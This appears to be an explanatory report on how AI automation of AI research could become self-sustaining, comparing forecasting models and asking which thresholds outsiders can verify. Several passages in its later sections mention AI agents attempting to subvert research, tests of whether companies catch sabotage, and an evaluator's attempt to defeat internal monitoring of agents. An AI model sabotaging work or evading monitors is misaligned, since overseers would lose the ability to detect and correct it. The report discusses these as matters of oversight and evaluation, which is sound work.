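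Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, and AI could improve the software quickly. Companies also have a strong incentive to train AI on chip workers' unwritten knowledge, because chip production is already struggling to meet demand. A sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her argument about this knowledge is persuasive for work that companies automate while the experts are still there to teach it, but less so for the thousands of minor suppliers further up the chain, where automation may not be profitable.

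Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI population would need once robots did most of the work. Cotra suggested that a few thousand might be enough. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are scattered across the world. For example, a mine in Chile would still need someone on site even if robots did 99% of the work there.

Cotra and Lee would both change their minds if robots don't develop as they expect. Cotra would watch the quality of robotic hands, the number of humanoid robots produced and the number of people needed to keep AI running, which she guesses is now in the tens of millions. Lee would look for humanoid robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He expects specialised machines to remain more economical, with people bringing them parts and fixing them.

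Lee's objections count strongly against self-sufficiency but less strongly against self-sustaining acceleration, which can happen while people still do some of the work. If machines did 95% of the work in making chips, the same number of people could run 20 times as many factories, and at 99% they could run 100 times as many. Compute could grow that much with a fixed human workforce, but growth would then stop unless machines took over more of the remaining work.

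## One milestone or a gradual transition

The work left to people may limit AI research just as it would limit chip production. If one last human task limits overall progress, feedback strength could stay low for years and then jump when AI learns that task. If each newly automated task helps a little, feedback strength would rise gradually. It could then exceed 1 while people still did some of the research, and no single ability would mark the change.

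### The argument from the last human task

Let f be the share of research work that AI can do, measured by the time people used to spend on it. By Amdahl's law, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f), even if AI does its part instantly. The limit is 10 times the original speed if AI can do 90% of the work, and 100 times if it can do 99%.

Suppose research consists of 100 equally long tasks. Automating the first raises the limit on research speed by 1%, and automating the ninetieth raises it by 10%. Automating the ninety-ninth doubles the limit, and automating the last removes it.

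Feedback strength can change just as abruptly. The table shows a laboratory that would have a feedback strength of 2 if AI did everything. The AI's speed on its own tasks rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency.

| Tasks left to people | Limit on research speed | Feedback strength if AI is 4 times as fast as people | Feedback strength if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2x | 0.4 | 0.02 |
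| 10 | 10x | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 20x | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 100x | 1.9 | just under 1 |
| 0 | none | 2 | 2 |

When AI is 100 times as fast as people, the laboratory spends most of its time waiting for people. Making the AI even faster then achieves little, so feedback strength passes one only when AI takes over the last task. When AI is 4 times as fast, feedback strength passes one with 20 tasks still left to people. A sudden change at the end therefore requires an AI that is far ahead of people at most tasks and can't do the others at all. The table leaves out the gain from AI learning further tasks as it improves, which would make the change more gradual.

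The limit of 1/(1 − f) depends on several other assumptions. If the last task originally took a thousandth of the time instead of a hundredth, research could become 1,000 times as fast before AI could do it. The formula also assumes that nobody waits for compute. If experiments take up half the original schedule and nothing can shorten them, automating 99% of the other work instead of 90% raises the limit only from 1.8 to 2 times the original speed.

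Finally, the formula assumes that the laboratory doesn't reorganise its work. If people approve every experiment, for instance, the laboratory could let AI approve the cheap ones and accept some waste. People would still have a task that AI can't do well, but it would take much less of their time.

### Mediocre before excellent

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. He reasoned that developers try to make each system as useful as possible, so they will accept a slow or clumsy version of a very valuable ability rather than wait for a good one.

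In a discussion of the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre version might come only a month, or even an hour, before the excellent one. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. A reactor with a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a factor of 1.001.

How strong this comparison is depends on how many generations pass. After 1,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves 37% of the original neutrons, while a factor of 1.001 gives 2.7 times as many. A reactor goes through 1,000 generations in minutes at most. If an AI development cycle takes six months, only ten fit into five years, and the same factors would shrink or grow a small lead by just 1%, so crossing the threshold this narrowly would change little for years.

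Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if a single discovery can make feedback strength leap, say from 0.5 to 2. He thinks evolution shows that such leaps are possible, because fairly small changes to an ape's brain made every field of science and engineering possible at once. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for usefulness in technology, whereas AI developers are. That is a reason to expect useful partial versions of important abilities, but it doesn't show that every important ability has one.

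Christiano's prediction about timing has been more accurate so far. AI has been contributing to its own development for much longer than a month, and METR still found its contributions limited in November 2026. A later discovery could still cause a leap.

Staff can also make the transition more gradual by moving to the work that remains. Suppose a production line has 100 stations with one person at each. If AI takes over 99 of them and the people there go home, the line runs no faster, because everything still has to pass through the one station AI can't run. If those people can all help at the remaining station, the line could run up to 100 times as fast, and it would have sped up with each station AI took over. Moving staff would probably help less in research, because an engineer who writes fast code for chips may be poor at choosing research directions, and a hundred people choosing directions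 would duplicate much of each other's work.

AI takes over some tasks, such as monitoring training runs, long before others, which spreads the early gains over several years. This unevenness could also make the end of the transition more abrupt, if one ability lags behind until AI is extremely fast at nearly everything else.

### A forecast without stages

The AI Futures Project's model has separate stages for coding, research taste and self-improvement without human researchers. Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR has no such stages. It tracks only the share of research tasks that AI can do:

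growth rate of A ∝ (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) measure the returns to labour and compute, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. L is divided by 1 − f because the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks.

The automated share f depends on effective compute (C × A). It follows an S-shaped curve that rises most steeply around 50% and approaches 100% without reaching it. Near the top, multiplying effective compute by a given factor removes about the same fraction of the remaining human work each time, so there is never a last task whose automation removes the human bottleneck on everything else.

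With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 90% to 99% automation requires about 930 times as much effective compute. At the growth rates he assumes for early 2026, that increase would take about two years and eight months. Each remaining task would then get ten times as much human labour, but research output would rise only 1.6-fold, because most of the returns in the model come from compute.

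| | AI Futures Project (December 2025) | METR (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Separate stages for coding and taste | Yes | No |
| Can AI take over all the work? | Yes | No, it only gets closer |
| Can progress keep accelerating with fixed inputs? | Yes, in some simulations | No |
| Forecast | Lifland: 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder | Median of 2032 for 99% automation |

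Both models treat the last tasks to be automated in a way that is partly a matter of convenience. The AI Futures Project's coding curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so that AI can do all the coding at a certain level of capability. Kwa considers 105% somewhat arbitrary. For his own model, he chose an ordinary S-shaped curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 100%.

In Kwa's equations, with staff and compute fixed, feedback strength equals α × v × f / β, where f is the automated share and v measures how quickly gains in effective compute turn into automation. Feedback strength therefore rises in proportion to the automated share, without a jump. With values from the middle of his ranges, it approaches only 0.11, and even the most favourable combination gives less than 0.8. So in this model, AI could do 99.9% of the research without making the acceleration self-sustaining.

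Most simulations still show 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, because automation increases the effect of growing staff and compute. The model therefore describes a transition that could transform AI research without ever becoming self-sustaining.

Kwa's model is not evidence that the real transition will go as it predicts, because he made deliberately cautious assumptions. He left out the effect of better research taste, and he assumed that tasks already automated never hold research up, so making AI faster at them brings no benefit. He says progress after full automation could be faster than his model predicts. He also built the model in about 15 hours, based its parameters on educated guesses, and doubts that anyone can test it on past data, since AI did very little research before 2025.

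Kwa found that the AI Futures Project's conclusions held up fairly well under his simplifications. Two models can thus give similar dates but differ on whether the change is sudden, so correctly forecasting the date would not show which kind of transition had happened.

### Growth spurts

Feedback strength can also rise above one and then fall back, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. In their example, the computing costs of two algorithms add up:

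1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI can improve only the second algorithm. Suppose that algorithm uses 99% of the compute at first, and that AI does all the research on it. The number of AI researchers rises with overall efficiency, λ = 1, and β = 0.5.

| Efficiency of the second algorithm | Its share of the compute | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
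| 1x | 99% | 1x | 1x |
| 10x | 91% | 9x | 2.7x |
| 33x | 75% | 25x | 3.3x |
| 100x | 50% | 50x | 2.5x |
| 1,000x | 9% | 91x | 0.3x |

Progress accelerates by itself until the second algorithm is 33 times as efficient as it was at the start. It then slows down, even though the laboratory has more AI researchers, because the algorithm they are improving uses a shrinking share of the compute. The first algorithm's share eventually grows from 1% to 91%, which limits further progress.

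A spurt can also end because the algorithm itself has little room left to improve. For example, kernels that already run at half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double their speed. Suppose each new AI closes half of the remaining gap to the maximum. The first makes the kernels 50% faster, the second 17%, and the third 7%.

The strength of the feedback could cross the value of one several times, rising as AI learns new kinds of work and falling as each kind is exhausted. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in reducing the cost of running trained models, and less with the basic design of the network.

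### An exact threshold without a visible event

AI self-improvement becomes self-sustaining at the exact moment feedback strength rises above one, but nothing noticeable has to happen then, as Burtsev also found. With outside inputs fixed, the growth rate just stops falling and starts to rise.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling each year, β is 0.5, and feedback strength rises steadily from 0.9 to 1.1 over twelve months. The growth rate then falls by about 1.4% in the first six months and recovers in the next six. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is far too uncertain to reveal a change this small. Real laboratories also keep buying chips, which would obscure the change even if the measurements were precise.

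A sudden jump in feedback strength would be much easier to see. If AI learned the last task that still required humans, and feedback strength immediately rose from just under 1 to 2, the growth rate would be 73% higher by the time efficiency had tripled, which would take less than a year.

A visible jump in progress can also happen without self-improvement becoming self-sustaining. For example, a new model might double the speed of research within weeks. If later models added little to that speed, progress would gradually slow again as ideas became harder to find. Feedback strength would have been below one both before and after the doubling.

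### What would separate the two views

Most of the evidence so far comes from a period for which both views make similar predictions. Kwa guessed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, enough for a speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times. The doubling at Anthropic shows that partial automation can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence about what happens as automation rises from 90% to 100%.

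A laboratory could help distinguish a gradual transition from a single milestone by measuring how much each new model raises research productivity relative to its gain in capability. If the transition is gradual, this ratio should rise fairly steadily from one model to the next. If it depends on automating one last task, the ratio should stay low or even fall as human work takes up more of the schedule, then jump when a model learns that task. A single jump would not be enough to show that the last task was decisive, since a temporary speedup could begin the same way. The laboratory would also have to check which work the new model had taken over.

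To tell which kind of transition is more likely, an AI developer could record how its researchers spend their time. A last-task bottleneck becomes more likely if their remaining hours are increasingly spent on one activity that successive models fail to shorten, while a gradual transition becomes more likely if the hours shrink across many activities. Kwa also suggests listing what AI automates each year and giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones, which would show how much automation a given gain in capability brings.

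A laboratory could also test whether a human task is indispensable. If people still choose all the large experiments, for example, the laboratory could let AI choose them for a few months in some randomly selected teams, with the same staff and compute as the others. If those teams made 80% as much progress as the others, the laboratory could trade some quality for speed, and the task would not set a hard limit. If they made almost no progress, AI would have to learn the task before the laboratory could run without people.

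## Which thresholds outsiders can verify

Only an AI company can run a trial that lets AI choose the large experiments. Outsiders have only tests of released models, public records, and whatever a company publishes or shows to evaluators it invites. Anthropic accepts that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

### The candidates compared

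In this table, "verifiable" means that someone with ordinary customer access could determine whether a released model has crossed the threshold. "Partly verifiable" means that outsiders can test part of the threshold but can't tell whether a laboratory has crossed it.

| Candidate | Public evidence | Private evidence needed | Main weakness | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | Tests on large software projects | Whether the company still needs its programmers | Tests don't show how much human review remains | Verifiable |
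| Improving a given score | Contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun | Results on the company's own training code | Small gains may vanish in large models | Verifiable |
| Diagnosing experiments | Trials on unpublished research questions | Records of failed runs and who found the fault | Trials are few and expensive | Partly verifiable |
| Reliability over weeks | Time horizons up to about 16 hours | Success rates and human rescues on real projects | Public tasks are too short and tidy | Partly verifiable |
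| Research taste | Choices among small experiments | Who chose the large experiments, and how they turned out | Good choices may take months to pay off | Partly verifiable |
| Checking its own work | Tests of released models as judges | How much training still relies on human grading | A good judge of old problems may fail on new ones | Partly verifiable |
| Full automation | Almost none | How fast research goes without people | No company wants to run the test | Not verifiable |
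| Specialised AI researcher | Scores on narrow and broad tasks | Efficiency gains with staff and compute held fixed | Benchmarks favour work that is easy to mark | Partly verifiable |
| Compute, chips and factories | Chip sales, data centres, company accounts | How the company divides its compute | Spending doesn't show whether labour could replace compute | Partly verifiable |
| Feedback strength above one | The pace of released models | Research inputs, and each new model's effect on research | Even the company might not notice the change | Not verifiable |

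Anyone can test a released model's coding ability by giving it a large project. The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" threshold is harder for outsiders to confirm, because it depends on whether a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

Public coding records show how much people use AI, but not how much it helps them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, accounts for 4.5% of the changes publicly recorded on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. The share of a company's code that AI writes is also a poor measure of productivity. One guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

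Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer can mislead in the same way. A comment on a post by Kwa suggests a check. Suppose engineers spent half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, they would have only twice as much time for the other work, so they could at most double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold rise would require that coding once took at least seven eighths of their time, or that they now write much more code for each result.

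Optimisation is the easiest ability to verify because anyone can re-run a solution, as METR did when it found that some models' apparent gains on the speedrun were not real. But public tests stop distinguishing better models from worse ones once scores reach the top of the scale. On one benchmark, where an AI must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale 15 months later.

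An AI's ability to carry out research projects is harder to test, because a question becomes much less useful once its answer is public. Kirgis and colleagues therefore used unpublished papers, but each paper works as a test only until its findings are published. OpenAI's success rates come from real research tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks and an AI system judges the results. Outsiders can't repeat either step.

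The best evidence of research taste would be a company's record of the directions it considered, chose and abandoned. Competitors would value the same record, since it would save them from repeating expensive failures.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Tests of released models also lag behind the models companies use internally. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models during METR's investigation, in research that no customer could observe. If ability doubles every four months and a company uses a model for four months before releasing it, public tests are one doubling behind.

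Some models may never become available to outsiders. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes a model that Anthropic called "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and intended only for internal use. He argues elsewhere that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos, though the unreleased models rule out that conclusion.

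Reviews by outside evaluators can have the same delay. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time METR published the review in May, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the review's conclusions did not apply to that model.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

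Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, provides the most detailed public figures on AI's role inside a laboratory. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels.

- *AL3, "collaborates":* AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
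- *AL4, "leads":* AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- *AL5, full autonomy:* AI identifies a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, it was at least collaborating on more than 90%, but it was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured. Anthropic plans to publish this index regularly, though the August value still appears to be the latest.

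According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, which it organised into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the automation levels.

Both copies could make the same mistakes, such as overlooking advice that a researcher gave in conversation and never wrote down. An evaluator with access to the records could check this with fairly little work. If each task counts equally, rating 400 randomly chosen tasks by hand would give the true share to within about 4 percentage points. But outsiders can't see the records, and even an evaluator who can would miss conversations that nobody recorded.

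The rise since February may also exaggerate the change in Claude's abilities. Each task counts in full as soon as it moves from "collaborates" to "leads". If many tasks were just below that line, a slight reduction in human direction could move a quarter of the work across it. The tasks also come from July, and some of them may not have existed in February.

Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data is another reason for caution, because researchers there gave agents much more work even though the agents' reliability barely improved. The same could be true at Anthropic, since a person can still supervise and correct an AI that "leads".

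The index also doesn't measure speed. By Amdahl's law, if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed therefore suggests that much of the benefit comes from work in which people and AI collaborate. An index of 100% at AL5 would be strong evidence that AI could continue the research without people, but progress might still be slowing.

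### OpenAI's hundredfold increase in coding inference

OpenAI has published a figure for the resources it gives to AI labour. It said in July 2026 that the share of research compute "devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold" in six months (quoted in Cunningham and colleagues). Internal coding inference means running models to write code for OpenAI's own staff.

This is better evidence than enthusiasm in a staff survey, because OpenAI could have used the same chips for experiments. It shows that the company thought AI labour was worth the chips, but not how much useful research the code produced or whether the agents used the extra compute efficiently.

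The quoted statement also doesn't give the starting share. A share that grows a hundredfold must start at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The difference affects estimates of feedback strength because Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. If staff and experiment compute tripled each year and coding inference grew at the rate OpenAI reported, research effort would grow about 3.3-fold a year with inference averaging 1% of research spending, and about 6.8-fold with inference averaging 10%. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, the return to research would be 0.93 in the first case and 0.58 in the second.

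### Measures that companies could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of AI's role in research. Three mainly concern oversight: tests of whether a company would catch sabotage, evaluations of misaligned behaviour, and counts of real attempts to subvert research. The other 11 could help verify the proposed thresholds.

| Measure | Threshold or quantity it bears on | How it could mislead |
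|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Coding, experimental skill and taste | Leaves out vague goals and long projects |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and both together | Full automation | Results depend on which people and tasks take part |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes |
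| Staff reports of productivity | Uplift | Novelty may inflate the answers |
| AI's part in major decisions | Taste in research directions | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Researchers' use of time | The last human bottleneck | Misses thinking away from the screen |
| Faults in AI's research output | Reliability and verification | Some faults appear much later |
| Number and performance of researchers | Full automation | Staff numbers may stay high until the end |
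| Division of compute among activities | Compute bottlenecks and AI labour | Customer demand also changes the division |
| Compute's share of research spending | Replacement of human labour | Larger training runs also raise it |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Independence from people | Practice may differ from the rules |

The share of spending that goes to compute, which Chan and colleagues call the capital share, is one of the easiest measures to calculate because companies already track these costs. The share should rise if AI replaces staff, but it can also rise when AI has taken over no work. For example, if a laboratory spends $300 million on staff and $700 million on compute, then doubles its compute budget for a larger training run, its capital share rises from 70% to 82%. A broader version would also count human labour in the supply chain, making it relevant to whether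 AI could sustain chip production.

How researchers spend their time would be more revealing, because it could show the last task where humans still slow the research. Software could record how long they spend on tasks such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output, perhaps with an AI classifying what is on their screens. Staff might reasonably object to such close monitoring, and the hours would not show how hard someone was thinking.

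Even accurate measures of automation could give little warning of a sudden acceleration. Chan and colleagues point out that automating a bottleneck could greatly speed up progress but barely change the measures. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation if they feared government intervention.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would allow a more direct estimate of feedback strength.

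| Term in their condition | Data they request |
|---|---|
| Return to research | Training compute since 2024; spending on staff, experiments and research inference, and the growth of each |
| Effect of capability on research effort | Inference's share of research spending; randomised trials of more capable models; AI's results on real training problems |
| Effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability | Efficiency gains measured at several scales |

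Inference's share of research spending would be especially useful to know. In one version of their model, an extra ECI point raises research effort by that share multiplied by γ (gamma), which compares the value of a more capable AI with the value of running more copies. Earlier studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Their threshold is 15% more research effort per point, which would require inference to make up at least half of research spending if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15.

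An outsider who knew the share could therefore check roughly whether the loop was close to sustaining itself. The result would be very rough because the estimates of γ combine two studies of older models on different tasks, and the method assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the share.

### What invited evaluators can check

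METR has had much more access than the public. METR's *Featured Research* lists several earlier projects with Anthropic, including reviews of its sabotage risk reports and an attempt to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents. In its May review, METR assessed an argument that Anthropic wrote, and gave little weight to the staff survey because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

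The investigation from 12 August to 29 October went further. According to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the data Anthropic provided included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark results for internal models, and forecasts for future ones. METR could use these data to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, which nobody could have done from released models alone.

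The public can't repeat that analysis. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, although METR could disclose whether its conclusions depended on what Anthropic removed. Infobae reports that METR thinks the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. According to Scripps News, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

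Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. Evidence that would verify a threshold does often describe how to reach it. But a total such as inference's share of spending would reveal much less than a description of a new training method.

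Anthropic also decides what evaluators may examine. In September it reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety work in one week of July. METR had planned to check how the company divides compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions, according to Globaia.

Anthropic promised in September to bring evaluators from several organisations into the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they are to have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees. Their tasks include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key measures, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. McCandlish mentioned the evaluators in November but did not report any findings or say whether they had started work, and it is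 unclear whether they had by December.

With the promised access, outsiders could rate a sample of the tasks in the automation index, count how often people rescue agents, and see who chooses the large experiments. They could also examine models before release and track how research changes when staff switch to a new model, which would help estimate the least certain term in the feedback condition.

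Anthropic keeps adding staff and compute, so records alone would still not show what happens when both stay fixed. The company would have to run a trial to find out. Evaluators would also have to combine their data with evidence from other companies to detect a loop like Burtsev's, which spans several laboratories.
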